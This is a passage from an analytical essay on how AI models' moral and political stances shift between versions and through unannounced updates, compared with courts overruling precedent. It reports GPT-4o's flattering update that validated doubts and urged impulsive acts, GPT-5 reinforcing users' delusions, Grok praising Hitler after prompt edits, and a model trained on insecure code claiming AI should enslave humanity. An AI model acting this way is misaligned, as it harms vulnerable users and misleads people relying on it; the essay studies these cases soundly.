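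Kaplan caused these changes himself and did not study a provider's updates. He also chose questions whose right answer, in his view, no reasonable reviewer would dispute, such as whether a model should accept being shut down by its operator. Contested moral questions have no such answer, but his baseline would still work for them if the researcher recorded whether the model condemns, accepts or declines to judge, instead of whether it behaves well.

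### Versions that differ

Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI, changed its treatment of liberal users on abortion between two named versions. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 conversations with AI systems from six companies. The scripted users were identical except for a randomly assigned political identity, which they revealed through small talk. Each then asked a question on a topic such as abortion and pressed twice for a direct answer. Two AI models from different developers scored the answers, and Timoneda checked their scores against human coding.

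Timoneda compared Grok 3 with the later Grok 4.3 and found that the older version moved its answers on abortion towards the user's views, whether the user was liberal or conservative. The newer version did this only for conservatives. The average position stayed flat between versions, so a test that gave each version a single score for political bias would have missed the change.

A model's average moral stance can stay the same between versions even when its answers to particular groups change. In a hypothetical example, answers are scored from 0 for the most liberal to 10 for the most conservative. The old version's answers score 3 for liberal users, 6 for moderates and 9 for conservatives. The new version's answers score 5, 5 and 8. The average is 6 for both versions, but liberals no longer get a liberal answer.

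Timoneda's results also complicate the idea that a model has one stance that can change. OpenAI's system gave every user a position on abortion that mirrored the user's politics, so it had no single stance of its own. Anthropic's Claude answered strongly conservative users 35% of the time and almost never answered anyone else, so it mostly declined to take a position. If a later version answered more often, users would notice a difference even if the opinions it gave were the same.

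The Grok comparison covers one pair of versions from one company, and xAI released others in between, so it does not show when the change happened or whether it happened all at once. A different kind of test also found Grok 4.3 less symmetrical than an earlier Grok. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave models matched requests about opposing political subjects, such as socialism and capitalism. Another model gave each pair of responses one grade for using similar rhetoric on both sides and another for helping as readily with one request as the other. Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 67.5% across the two grades, the best of any leading model in the main comparison, and Grok 4.3 averaged 48.4%, the worst.

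Phan and colleagues measured even-handedness, which is different from stance. A model could do well on their test while harshly criticising every religion, or do badly without stating any opinion if it criticised Christianity at length and declined to criticise Islam, as GPT-5.5 did in one of their examples. The drop between the two Grok models therefore doesn't show that Grok's stance on anything changed. It also may not be a fair comparison of old and new, since a "Fast" edition may differ from the main model in ways other than its date.

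Newer versions also differ from older ones in how they reason about moral dilemmas. In *Unveiling moral development in generative AI chatbots*, Han and Chua (2026) used a psychological test with five stories, such as one about a father who considers stealing food for his starving family from a rich man who is hoarding it. The test asks what the character should do and which considerations matter most. Test-takers score higher on its main scale when they put principles such as rights and justice ahead of self-interest or existing rules. Han and Chua gave the full test ten times to each of four chatbots in late August 2025.

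Claude 4 averaged 63.0 on that scale, and its successor, Claude 4.1, averaged 57.6. OpenAI's scores rose from 59.4 for ChatGPT 4o to 63.8 for ChatGPT 5. Repeated runs of the same chatbot typically varied by only one to three points, so variation between runs is unlikely to explain either difference. Han and Chua suggest that Claude 4.1's training included more frequent adjustments to its behaviour, but their study could not test this. The scores are also a poor guide to verdicts. Two versions could both approve of the father's theft, one because property rights have limits and the other because families come first.

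Some older results come closer to showing a stance that changes and then changes back. Neumann and colleagues asked three versions of GPT-3.5, released between June 2023 and January 2024, to rate how much harm various claims could do to particular groups. The model answered as a man, as a woman or with no persona. For claims about LGBTQ issues, its ratings as a man rose by 1.86 points at the first update and fell by 1.07 at the second. For claims about illegal immigration, its ratings without a persona rose by 1.82 points over the whole period, while its ratings as a woman fell by 1.05.

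Neumann and colleagues included harmless control statements, such as "A circle is round", whose ratings should not have changed. Those ratings also moved, by 0.19 to 0.55 points. Around half a point of movement may therefore reflect a change in how the model used the rating scale, but the larger shifts are well beyond that. They are still indirect evidence about moral stances, because a model playing a man worried about a claim is predicting someone else's view. That prediction may change after an update even if the answers the model gives as itself do not.

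Open-weight models change between generations as well. In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three successive generations of four model families (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma) on five trustworthiness benchmarks. They worded the prompts in three ways, for a total of 180 evaluations and 36,000 individual answers. The average change from one generation to the next was well above what they would expect from chance alone, even when they left out any one benchmark or family. They conclude that a developer should not carry a trust score over to a new version without measuring it again.

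Trustworthiness covers more than morality, so a model can become more trustworthy without changing its view of any moral question. *The Moving Target* also averages the size of the changes regardless of direction, so its main result doesn't show whether a family of models improved steadily or got better and then worse. A study by Naser, also from 2026, is more relevant because it traced changes in moral values across released versions of 14 models. But in his review of earlier work, Kaplan objects that none of the studies of released models he lists, including Naser's, states how small a change it could detect. Without that figure, it's hard to know which of the reported changes exceed the ordinary variation in a single model's answers.

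### Evidence of stability

Models can also give steady moral judgments. In *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines*, Oliver, Crawley and colleagues (2026) showed models from six companies 90 short scenes in which somebody does something wrong, and asked them to rate each scene from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong). The scenes come from *moral foundations theory*, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. Each model rated all the scenes five times, in a different order each time.

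GPT-4 scored 0.77 on a measure of agreement between repeated ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement. Gemini 2.0 Flash was the least steady at 0.51, and the other four models scored between 0.69 and 0.76. GPT-4, Claude, Grok 3 and Mistral had similar average ratings, between 2.26 and 2.29, although they came from four different companies, one of them French. Ratings from DeepSeek V-3, a Chinese model, were harsher, averaging 2.69, and Gemini's were more lenient, averaging 2.10. Oliver and colleagues describe the moral profiles as mostly stable, both within each model and from one model to another.

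This is good evidence that models have moral tendencies, but it doesn't show that updates preserve them, because Oliver and colleagues tested only one version from each company and finished all five rounds within five hours. Their method may also have made the models look steadier than they are in everyday use. They set the randomness to its minimum and told each model in the opening instructions that its answers should reflect consistent patterns of moral reasoning.

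The models were also most consistent about sanctity, which covers acts that people find degrading or disgusting, and much less so about loyalty and authority. Gemini's agreement score for loyalty was only 0.05, so its ratings of those scenes varied almost at random. A self-disagreement rate averaged over all subjects would therefore be too high for sanctity, where it could hide a real change, and too low for loyalty, where it could make noise look like a real change.

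The resemblance between companies suggests that stances may survive an update. If four companies working separately produce models with nearly the same average severity, something they share must be causing the similarity, perhaps their training text or similar ideas about how an assistant should behave. A company's next model will share at least as much with its predecessor as with a rival's model. But averages can hide differences between subjects, just as Grok's flat average hid its treatment of liberals.

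Several studies that found changes between versions also found some stability. All four chatbots that Han and Chua tested fell into the highest of the test's seven overall categories in all ten runs. Principles carried less weight in Claude 4.1 than in Claude 4, but they still carried the most weight. Among the GPT-3.5 versions that Neumann and colleagues tested, ratings of claims about abortion did not change significantly at the second update in any persona. Ratings of LGBTQ claims rose and fell between versions in a man's persona but stayed stable throughout in a woman's.

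*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) provides direct evidence of continuity between versions. Kirgis presented 116 scenes from the same source to 21 models from six companies, with up to six models per company. When he plotted the models by their moral judgments, those from the same company tended to be close together. The tightest group consisted of all the OpenAI models in the study that came after GPT-3.5 Turbo. Someone who moved from one of those models to the next would probably have seen a smaller change in moral judgment than someone who switched to another company.

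If a researcher asks a model ten questions before and after an update and finds no significant difference, the update may still have changed the model's stance a lot, because such a small test can miss large changes. Kaplan's practice of stating the largest change that a test could have missed would help most here, because it would separate evidence of stability from a lack of evidence. None of the studies that found continuity gives such a figure for the change between two versions.

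These results support the claim that a release can change some of a model's moral stances, sometimes by a lot, while leaving the rest much as they were. They don't support the stronger claim that moral stances change with every version, but the third premise of the argument about moral leads doesn't depend on it, since the premise is only that a new version may keep a stance or drop it. People who use a model still can't tell in advance which of its stances the next release will change.

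### A steady move away from public opinion

Models' moral stances can shift in a consistent direction between versions. Kirgis compared the models' ratings with those of a nationally representative sample of Americans who had judged the same scenes in an earlier study. One scene, about loyalty, has an employee joking with competitors about how badly his company did last year. Most models rated breaches of loyalty, authority and sanctity less severely than the public did, and breaches of care, fairness and liberty more severely. For almost every AI company, as its models became larger and more capable, their ratings moved further from the public's, and in the same direction.

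Steady movement like this differs from a reversal, even if each update is equally large. Suppose one company's models rate the disloyal employee at 2.0, 1.7, 1.4 and 1.1 over four versions, while another's rate him at 2.0, 1.7, 2.0 and 1.7. Both change by 0.3 at every release, so a measure that ignores direction, like the main one in *The Moving Target*, would give them the same score. But a user of the first company's models could guess the next version's rating, although her teaching materials would still go out of date.

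The direction of change matters more to a moral lead than its size. A company whose models keep moving in the same direction keeps its lead with each release, because every new version goes further than the last. But this is only a lead if public opinion later moves the same way, for example if people come to care less about loyalty to employers. Otherwise, the models' views are just growing more different from the public's.

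Kirgis calls his results "provocative, but preliminary", citing the small number of questions and single sample of people. His comparison also doesn't separate the effects of size and age. The models closest to public opinion were both smaller and older, and companies keep releasing small, cheap models alongside large ones. A business that replaced a large old model with a small new one might therefore get answers closer to public opinion. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of research using psychological tests on AI models, also reports trends in values across versions of the same family, which fits the steady pattern better than the reversing one. Han and Chua's results fit the steady pattern less well, since the newer Claude scored lower on moral reasoning and the newer ChatGPT scored higher.

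### The training stage that sets a stance

These comparisons cover only finished versions, so they can't show which part of training changed a model's stance. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tested small Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models repeatedly during training. They started with models that had only been pretrained, then trained them on sample answers (*supervised fine-tuning*) and afterwards on pairs of preferred and rejected answers (*preference optimisation*).

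Their test has 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration and abortion. The model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o estimated how likely each answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these classifications by hand and agreed with 92% of them. The model's stance on a topic is three probabilities, each averaged over all the questions and answers on that topic. The drift in each probability is its value after a stage of training minus its value before. For example, if a model's probability of a neutral answer on immigration rises from 0.30 to 0.68, the drift is 0.38.

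The smallest Llama model drifted toward neutral answers when researchers fine-tuned it on WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. Neutral answers came close to their peak after only 9% of the training steps. When the same starting model was fine-tuned on a different collection, Alpaca, it hardly became more neutral, and its probability of supporting immigration rose by 0.15. Pretraining was identical in both cases, so the choice of sample answers used for fine-tuning explains the difference.

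Neither collection is about immigration. Alpaca is meant to teach models to follow general instructions, and a developer might well adopt such a dataset to make a model more useful without thinking about politics. The next version's position on immigration could then change without anyone at the company having decided that it should. A court's ruling can have effects that the judges did not foresee, but a court does not change its position on immigration as an accidental result of unrelated administrative work.

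Bhatia and colleagues found that preference optimisation usually changed models' stances much less. They compared three training methods using a popular set of preference data, and support for abortion rose by between 0.05 and 0.11. They describe the changes at this stage as minimal, which is fair for abortion but less so for climate change, where support rose by 0.20 under one method, 0.27 under another and only 0.01 under the third. They attribute the generally small effect to the fact that the preferred and rejected answers in ordinary preference data tend to express the same values. For example, if a rater chooses the clearer of two neutral answers about abortion, that choice doesn't train the model towards either stance. When the researchers built pairs of answers that did differ in values, preference optimisation could change a model's stance, by an amount that depended on the method.

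A developer that replaces its sample answers may therefore lose a stance that it would have kept by reusing them. A stance can also pass from one company's model to another's. The chatbot answers in WildChat came from GPT-3.5, which often refused to take sides, and Bhatia and colleagues think this is probably why models trained on those answers became more neutral. If so, GPT-3.5's caution carried over to later models without serving as a precedent for them.

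It is uncertain how far this applies to the models most people use. Bhatia and colleagues studied models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and used public datasets rather than companies' private ones. They did not study what pretraining contributes. Kirgis thought models might group by company because of the training stages after pretraining, but he could not show this from the models' answers alone.

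### Following one question through many versions

Almost nobody has tracked how every version of a model answers a single contested question, such as whether it is wrong to eat meat from factory farms. Most studies compare two or three versions, or give each version an overall score across many questions. *The Moral Consistency Pipeline* (2025) makes the related criticism that methods for checking AI models generally judge outputs separately instead of tracing how a model's moral reasoning develops over time. The *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2024) covers a longer series. It tested dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare in an accident on dated GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 releases, spanning about a year from March 2023, and on later models. Few people have changed how they live because of a chatbot's answer to such a dilemma, whereas questions about meat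 or abortion bear on choices that users actually make.

A study of the factory-farming question would not be hard to design. A researcher could write 30 versions of the question, ask every new model each one 20 times on the day of its release, and count how often the model condemns factory farming, accepts it or declines to judge. Those 600 answers would show the model's stance, and comparing one half of the repeats with the other would give its self-disagreement rate. The researcher would have to test each model with reasoning on and off, and with users of different politics, because Kaplan and Timoneda found that each of these can hide a change. After ten releases, she could tell a steady trend from a series of reversals.

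Researchers can no longer test retired closed models, and records from the time help only in part. One saved answer to a question about factory farming shows what answer a withdrawn model gave once, but not how often it would have given the opposite one. Even if its successor clearly contradicts that answer, the stance may not have changed between versions.

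## Changes made without notice

Researchers who compare GPT-4o with GPT-5 know they are looking at two versions. But a provider can also change a model's answers without changing its name, so users have little reason to look for a difference. A *silent change* is a change in a model's stance that its provider did not announce.

A provider can announce an update without disclosing that the model's stance on an issue has changed. It might tell users that the model now writes better, but not that the model has also become less willing to condemn factory farming. The provider may leave this out because it doesn't know about the change.

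### How a stance changes under the same name

Silent changes can happen by five routes, which differ in who could detect them:

- *A moved alias*: the provider points a general model name at a new version. A software developer can detect this by putting the same questions to the old and new snapshots, as long as the provider still offers both. Most users of a chat app have no such choice.
- *An edited system prompt*: the weights stay the same, but the provider changes the standing instructions. If it publishes its prompts, anyone can compare today's text with last week's. Otherwise outsiders have to infer the edit from the model's answers.
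- *Further training under the same name*: the provider replaces the weights without offering the old ones separately. ChatGPT users had received five major updates to GPT-4o under that one name by May 2025, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). To detect a change of this kind, an outsider needs a record of the earlier answers.
- *Routing*: the provider passes some requests to a different model. OpenAI has said that it might move sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to GPT-5 or to a model that reasons first. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, found no indication that this happens when developers call GPT-4o through the programming interface, so researchers would have to test it by hand in the chat app.
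- *An unintended side effect*: the developer retrains a model for one purpose and changes its stance on something else. Kaplan cites an experiment in which training on insecure computer code led a model to assert, in answer to unrelated questions, that AI should enslave humanity. The developer is best placed to catch such effects because it can examine the model's internal activity as well as its answers, but it has to test subjects that it never meant to change.

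Asking the model whether it has changed doesn't help because, as Kaplan points out, its description of itself comes from the same weights that may have changed.

Ordinary users would also struggle to notice a small shift. Suppose a model condemned factory farming in 70% of its answers last month and does so in 50% this month. Someone who asked once each month has a 50% chance of getting conflicting answers. But she would have had a 42% chance even if the model had stayed the same, so conflicting answers are very weak evidence that it changed.

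### Changes that repeated testing revealed

Kirgis and colleagues found a reversal in how ChatGPT-5 behaved in long conversations. They accessed the model through an alias that, according to OpenAI's documentation, points to the snapshot currently used in ChatGPT. Another AI model played a trusting, suggestible user for 20 turns. The conversations had 14 openings, including ones in which the user showed signs of mania or suspected that somebody was controlling the weather.

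The graders looked for four harmful behaviours: flattering the user, raising the emotional stakes, reinforcing delusions and giving harmful advice. They also looked for four helpful ones: disagreeing, calming the user, steering the conversation somewhere safer and suggesting outside help. They rated each instance from 1 to 3 for strength.

Kirgis and colleagues ran their tests in early October 2025 and compared the results with those from mid-August, shortly after the launch of GPT-5, using the same 14 openings. In August, harmful behaviour outweighed helpful behaviour by roughly ten to one, but by October helpful behaviour was ahead. They describe the October gap as similar in size to August's, but their average scores for October, 5.05 for helpful behaviour and 1.95 for harmful, give a ratio of about 2.6 to 1.

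GPT-4o scored about the same on both dates, so a difference in how the two sets of tests were run probably does not explain the reversal. However, in an addendum to GPT-5's system card, published in late October 2025, OpenAI reported that it had updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October to respond better to people in distress. If the October tests ran on that version, OpenAI did announce the change, and the alias worked as its documentation described. But a business that had built a counselling tool on the alias in August would still have ended up with a very different model.

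These tests measured moral behaviour as well as tone, because whether to humour a deluded person or urge him to seek help is a moral question. ChatGPT-5 went from mostly doing one to mostly doing the other. The researchers did not ask for its opinion on any contested issue, so the reversal shows a change in how it treated users but is not evidence that its views on abortion or meat changed.

An earlier project shows how hard it can be to trace a change to its cause. In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) followed 12 models through the campaign. They asked more than 12,000 questions, most of them every day, from 23 July to 12 November 2024. Software turned each answer into a list of 384 numbers representing its meaning, and the researchers measured how far each day's answers lay from the average for the whole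 period. A sudden, lasting jump, which they call a *step change*, suggested that something about the model had changed, especially if the model had no internet access and could not have read the news.

The researchers found step changes on 3 September, 24 September and 2 October. The cause is known only for the October change, when OpenAI moved the GPT-4o alias from its May snapshot to its August one. On 3 September several GPT and Claude models changed together, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the researchers were calling by a dated snapshot. The study's Perplexity model also changed that day. Rival companies have little reason to update their models on the same day, so a change in the researchers' own software could explain the jump at least as well as a silent update could.

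The example Cen and colleagues give is also a change of manner. They asked how the popular vote would divide between men and women. Before 3 September, Claude 3.5 Sonnet typically replied that an accurate prediction was impossible. Afterwards it still declined to answer, but it apologised first and then said that it could not predict the result with any certainty. A measure based on the meaning of whole answers will register a new apology as well as a new opinion, so somebody has to read the answers before concluding that a sudden change in the measure reflects a change of stance.

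### Changes that users noticed

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 was easier to spot. OpenAI finished releasing it on Friday 25 April, and the new version was noticeably more flattering. It also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday the company could see that the model was not behaving as it should. It edited the system prompt late that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI reported in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

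OpenAI had not intended this. It had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. It believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the signal that had limited flattery. The new version did well in automated tests, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the release process included no specific test for sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update. The company admitted that it had not proactively announced the update because it expected the effect to be subtle.

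A change in a model's manner, such as more flattery, can also change its moral verdicts. Suppose a man asks whether he was right to stop speaking to his sister because she forgot his birthday. A balanced model might tell him that he overreacted, while a flattering one would praise him for standing up for himself. The update changed the answer he would get, although nobody at OpenAI had changed their mind about families. The company later wrote that one of its biggest lessons was how many people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

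Changes to Grok in 2025 involved moral and political positions more directly, and most came from edits to its system prompt. In February, Grok briefly blocked results saying that Elon Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, blamed an employee who had changed the prompt without approval. On 14 May, somebody made another unauthorised edit, and Grok began repeating false claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa. In a statement quoted by IT-Online, xAI said the edit directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and violated the company's policies and values. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI also admitted somebody had bypassed its review process for prompt changes. xAI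 promised to publish its prompts from then on.

In July, xAI deliberately changed the prompt, instructing Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated and to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased. Musk had told users on Friday 4 July that Grok was significantly improved and that they should notice a difference, but he did not say what the change was. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) dates the edit to the weekend of 5 and 6 July, while an expert quoted in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) dates it to Monday 7 July. By Tuesday 8 July, Grok was praising Hitler and posting antisemitic stereotypes, and xAI removed the "politically incorrect" instruction the same day.

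xAI later apologised and gave its own explanation. In the statement that KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes, the company blamed an update to code that ran before requests reached the bot. The update was active for 16 hours and had nothing to do with the underlying language model. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* adds that, according to xAI, outdated code had left Grok susceptible to extremist posts by users of X. If this is right, a model went from ordinary answers to praise for Hitler and back without any retraining.

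The New York Times looked for less conspicuous shifts by putting 41 political questions to Grok through the programming interface, using system prompts from different times, as The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes. This method isolates the effect of the prompt as long as the underlying model stays the same. By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved more than half of the answers to the right. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to a Times passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). xAI therefore probably wanted only some of the effects of its edits.

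On 8 July, Grok answered that there were potentially infinite genders, and on 11 July that there were only two. In May it had declined to say whether the American left or right had been more violent since 2016, but with the July prompt it named the left. The answer about violence is a factual claim with political implications, unlike praise for Hitler, which is plainly a moral judgment.

xAI announced another edit that month after users noticed that Grok 4, when asked for its opinion, sometimes searched for Musk's. The new prompt, which The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) quotes, required answers to come from independent analysis, "not from any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". This is close to the opposite of stare decisis, because xAI instructed its model to give Grok's earlier views no weight.

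### Courts that narrow a precedent without overruling it

A court normally overrules a precedent openly, as the Supreme Court did in *Slaughter*, but it can also leave a precedent without force while claiming to follow it. The legal scholar Barry Friedman calls this *stealth overruling* in *The Wages of Stealth Overruling* (2010). He uses the term only when the later decision is inconsistent with the precedent's reasoning and the justices conceal the inconsistency. The term does not cover a decision that honestly distinguishes a precedent by identifying a difference that matters under the precedent's own reasoning.

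Friedman's main example is *Miranda v. Arizona* (1966), which requires police to warn suspects in custody, before questioning them, that they may stay silent and have a lawyer. If the police give no warning, prosecutors cannot use the answers to prove guilt. Later decisions reduced the consequences for police of ignoring the rule. *Harris v. New York* (1971) let prosecutors use answers given without a warning to challenge a defendant's testimony. *Oregon v. Elstad* (1985) generally allowed a confession that followed a proper warning, even if the suspect had already confessed without one. *United States v. Patane* (2004) let prosecutors introduce a gun that police had found because of an answer given without a warning.

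The Court never overruled *Miranda*, and it upheld the decision by name in *Dickerson*, but the decision's legal effect shrank. Someone who knew the warnings from television could easily have believed they protected suspects as much as ever. Friedman thinks justices overrule by stealth mainly to avoid the publicity of doing it openly, and he objects that this lets them change the Constitution's meaning without public supervision. An alias can mislead people in much the same way, because a model's name can stay the same while its answers change.

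But even a court that narrows a precedent quietly publishes every decision that does so, often with a dissent objecting to the change, and Friedman could build his case from those opinions. Closed models have no comparable public record. The published decisions can even warn people who follow the courts closely. Lawyers who read *Seila Law* in 2020 had six years to prepare for the end of *Humphrey's Executor*. A silent change to a model gives no such warning, and users may not learn of it until it has already affected them.

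Judges also know what they are deciding, even when they describe it misleadingly, whereas OpenAI did not know in April 2025 that the model it was about to release encouraged impulsive decisions. More candour would not have helped, because the company had not run the test that would have revealed this behaviour.

### What providers disclose

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI admitted that its release notes had not said enough about the April changes. It promised to announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT's models and to explain their known limitations. But even when a provider publishes release notes for every update, they can be too vague to reveal a change of stance. OpenAI described its five major updates to GPT-4o as focused on personality and helpfulness, terms that would cover both a warmer greeting and a new readiness to take the user's side in a family quarrel.

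System cards, in which developers report how they tested a model, contain more detail. But OpenAI publishes them for big launches, so a series of smaller updates can change a model substantially between cards. The October 2025 addendum for GPT-5 was a useful exception, since it compared the updated model with the August one. It covered sensitive conversations, though, not moral opinions in general.

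Published system prompts give the most precise record because readers can see exactly which words have changed. Anthropic's archive goes back to July 2024, and the software developer Simon Willison used it to compare the prompts for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. xAI's GitHub page, now under the name SpaceXAI, also still has a public collection of Grok's prompts, although Willison (2026) calls Anthropic the only major lab that publishes the prompts for its chat products.

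A public archive of system prompts is only useful if it is complete. When xAI explained Grok's antisemitic posts, it quoted an instruction not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, pointed out that this sentence was missing from xAI's published prompt history. Anyone monitoring that history would have missed an instruction that xAI itself partly blamed for the posts. Willison recommended that xAI publish each prompt automatically when it goes into use. Even a complete archive would not record retraining, which can change a model's answers while the prompt stays the same.

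The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard by researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures disclosure more broadly. Companies averaged 40 points out of 100 in the 2025 edition, down from 58 in 2024, with IBM scoring 95 and xAI 14. Part of the fall may reflect new indicators and newly included companies, so it does not prove that any one company became more secretive. The total is also a poor guide to unannounced changes, because a company can earn points for describing its training data or energy use without telling anyone when its model's answers change.

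### Is silence worse than an open reversal?

Changing a model without notice has some advantages. Many users were distressed when OpenAI openly withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, and some of them might have adapted to a gradual, unannounced change without much trouble. An announcement can also turn a small correction into a political dispute. If a provider said its model would now be slightly less critical of abortion, campaigners on both sides would probably read more into the update than it contained. And some changes are plainly improvements even for users who don't know about them, such as training a model to suggest a doctor to a person in a manic episode.

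This defence works only while nobody notices the change. Users noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days, and the company withdrew the update. The shifts in Grok's answers on government and the economy were less obvious, and reporters needed 41 questions and a set of old prompts to measure them. Leaving changes unannounced therefore protects small, steady ones much better than dramatic ones. People are also least able to contest these small changes, because they do not know about them. The known cases are weak evidence of how common such changes are, since undetected ones are missing from the record.

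People who rely on a model's stance lose more when it changes without notice. Suppose a forum uses a model to classify 1,000 posts a day as cruel or not. An unannounced update changes 3% of the classifications, and the forum finds out after 90 days. By then the model has classified 2,700 posts differently than the old version would have, and nobody at the forum chose the new standard or could explain it to the users affected. If the provider had described the change on the first day, the forum could have tested the new version, warned its users or moved to another model. The notice might have caused complaints, but they would have reached people who could still act on them.

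Giving notice doesn't have to delay an urgent correction. OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o immediately and explained its decision the same week. A provider can also withhold details that would help people misuse a model. For example, it can say that answers about stalking have become stricter without listing the phrases that trigger a refusal. So when people rely on a stance, reversing it openly is usually better than reversing it silently, even though this causes more distress at the time. The case for openness is weaker when nobody has relied on the old stance, or when the change is too small to affect what anyone would do.

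## Whether changing position costs credibility

A provider that openly reverses its model's stance gives users a chance to adjust, but also reminds them that the next answer may change too. This raises the question of whether the next answer is less credible as a result.

A stance's *credibility* is the weight a listener has reason to give it when she cannot check all the arguments herself. *Trust* is an attitude towards the source, and it differs from credibility because people often give a stance more or less weight than they have reason to. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of how users scrutinise chatbots' answers, separates trust from reliance, which is a choice to act on an answer. *Popularity* is the number of people who already agree, and a stance that is ahead of moral opinion has little of it at first. *Legitimacy* is a court's accepted right to decide. A citizen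 may think the Supreme Court was entitled to rule on abortion, and obey the ruling, without giving any weight to the justices' moral views.

### A stance that costs nothing to drop

The argument that keeping the same position adds to credibility draws on the theory of *costly signals*. A builder's ten-year guarantee on a roof is better evidence of good work than his own praise of it. Honoring the guarantee would cost a bad builder far more than a good one, so a bad builder is less likely to offer it.

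In 1994 the political scientist James Fearon applied similar reasoning to threats of war. A leader who publicly threatens another country and then backs down may lose support at home, which Fearon called an *audience cost*. Leaders who expect to back down therefore have a reason not to make the threat, and a rival government can take a public threat more seriously than a private one. Michael Tomz tested the idea in survey experiments published in 2007. Americans judged a president more harshly for threatening force and backing down than for staying out of the dispute.

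Fearon and Tomz wrote about leaders and voters, but their reasoning can extend to moral stances. When a court takes a position, later judges have to deal with it, and the court may lose credibility if it soon overrules itself, so a judge who has doubts can decide the case on narrower grounds. If a developer can drop its model's condemnation of factory farming at the next release and lose nothing, users can learn little from the condemnation about how confident the developer is.

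Keeping a position even when doing so is hard shows only that the person is confident, and confident people can be wrong. Members of a flat-earth society who keep their view through decades of ridicule are probably sincere, but their persistence would support the view only if people with good reasons were more likely to persist than people without them.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that a stance is well grounded, meaning that good reasons support it. Suppose also that 80% of well-grounded stances survive ten years of challenge, compared with 20% of ungrounded ones. Out of 50 stances of each kind, 40 well-grounded ones and 10 ungrounded ones would survive. Learning that the stance has survived therefore raises the probability that it is well grounded to 40 out of 50, or 80%. If both kinds survived equally often, the probability would stay at 50%.

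A court's rulings and a model's stances might survive at equal rates because the developer changes its training data for unrelated reasons, so stances last or disappear by chance. The rates might also be equal because the court follows its past rulings too strictly. Between 1898 and 1966 the House of Lords treated all its own rulings as binding, so a ruling's survival was no evidence that the law lords still thought it right.

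Stare decisis can therefore make survival less informative. A court that defers heavily to precedent might keep 95% of its well-grounded rulings and 70% of its ungrounded ones. A ruling's survival would then raise the probability that it is well grounded from 50% to only about 58%. An overruling would be more informative, because a court that is slow to overrule mostly does so when something is wrong. Here, only 14% of overruled decisions would be well grounded, compared with 20% of the dropped stances in the earlier example.

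If precedent does make a court more credible when it takes the lead on a moral question, much of that gain probably exists on the day of the ruling, before anyone has challenged it. Judges who know that a ruling will be hard to undo have a reason to think harder before they make it. Suppose this care leads a court to take a bold moral position in 60% of the cases where good reasons support it and 20% of the cases where they don't. A listener who initially thought both kinds of case equally likely should then be 75% confident that good reasons support the court's position. If a developer's model takes such positions 60% of the time in both kinds of case, the listener should remain at 50%. These figures are invented, and whether judges really are this much more careful is an open question.

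### Correction, pressure and accident

The main objection to this argument is that reliable sources change their minds when the evidence changes. A doctor who still prescribed exactly what she learned in 1980 would be less credible than one who had kept up with research.

The example of 100 stances supports the objection. A stance's survival was informative in that example because the source had dropped 40 of its 50 ungrounded stances. If the source had never dropped any, it would still hold all 100, and only half would be well grounded. So revising a stance makes that stance less credible, but it can make the stances the source keeps more credible.

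It has this effect only if the source tends to change for good reasons. A change of stance can be:

- *a correction*, in which the source finds a better argument or learns a relevant fact;
- *yielding to pressure*, in which customers, politicians or an owner push the source into a new position and the arguments stay the same;
- *an accident*, in which the stance changes as a side effect of something else.

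If a source changes its position to correct an error, a listener has more reason to believe the views it still holds. If it changed under pressure, she should be warier of its views on any subject where someone could apply similar pressure. If it changed by accident, that suggests its original position had little to do with reasons.

When a court changes position, outsiders can look for the cause in its published opinions and in any change of membership. If the judges have changed but the arguments have not, the court is less likely to be correcting a mistake. Saks and Borgida (2026), in *How People Reason About Stare Decisis*, quote Justice Amy Coney Barrett's warning that a court whose opinions change with its membership might look partisan. New judges can still be right to correct their predecessors, and judges' published reasons may differ from their actual ones, so outsiders can infer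 the likely cause but can seldom be certain of it.

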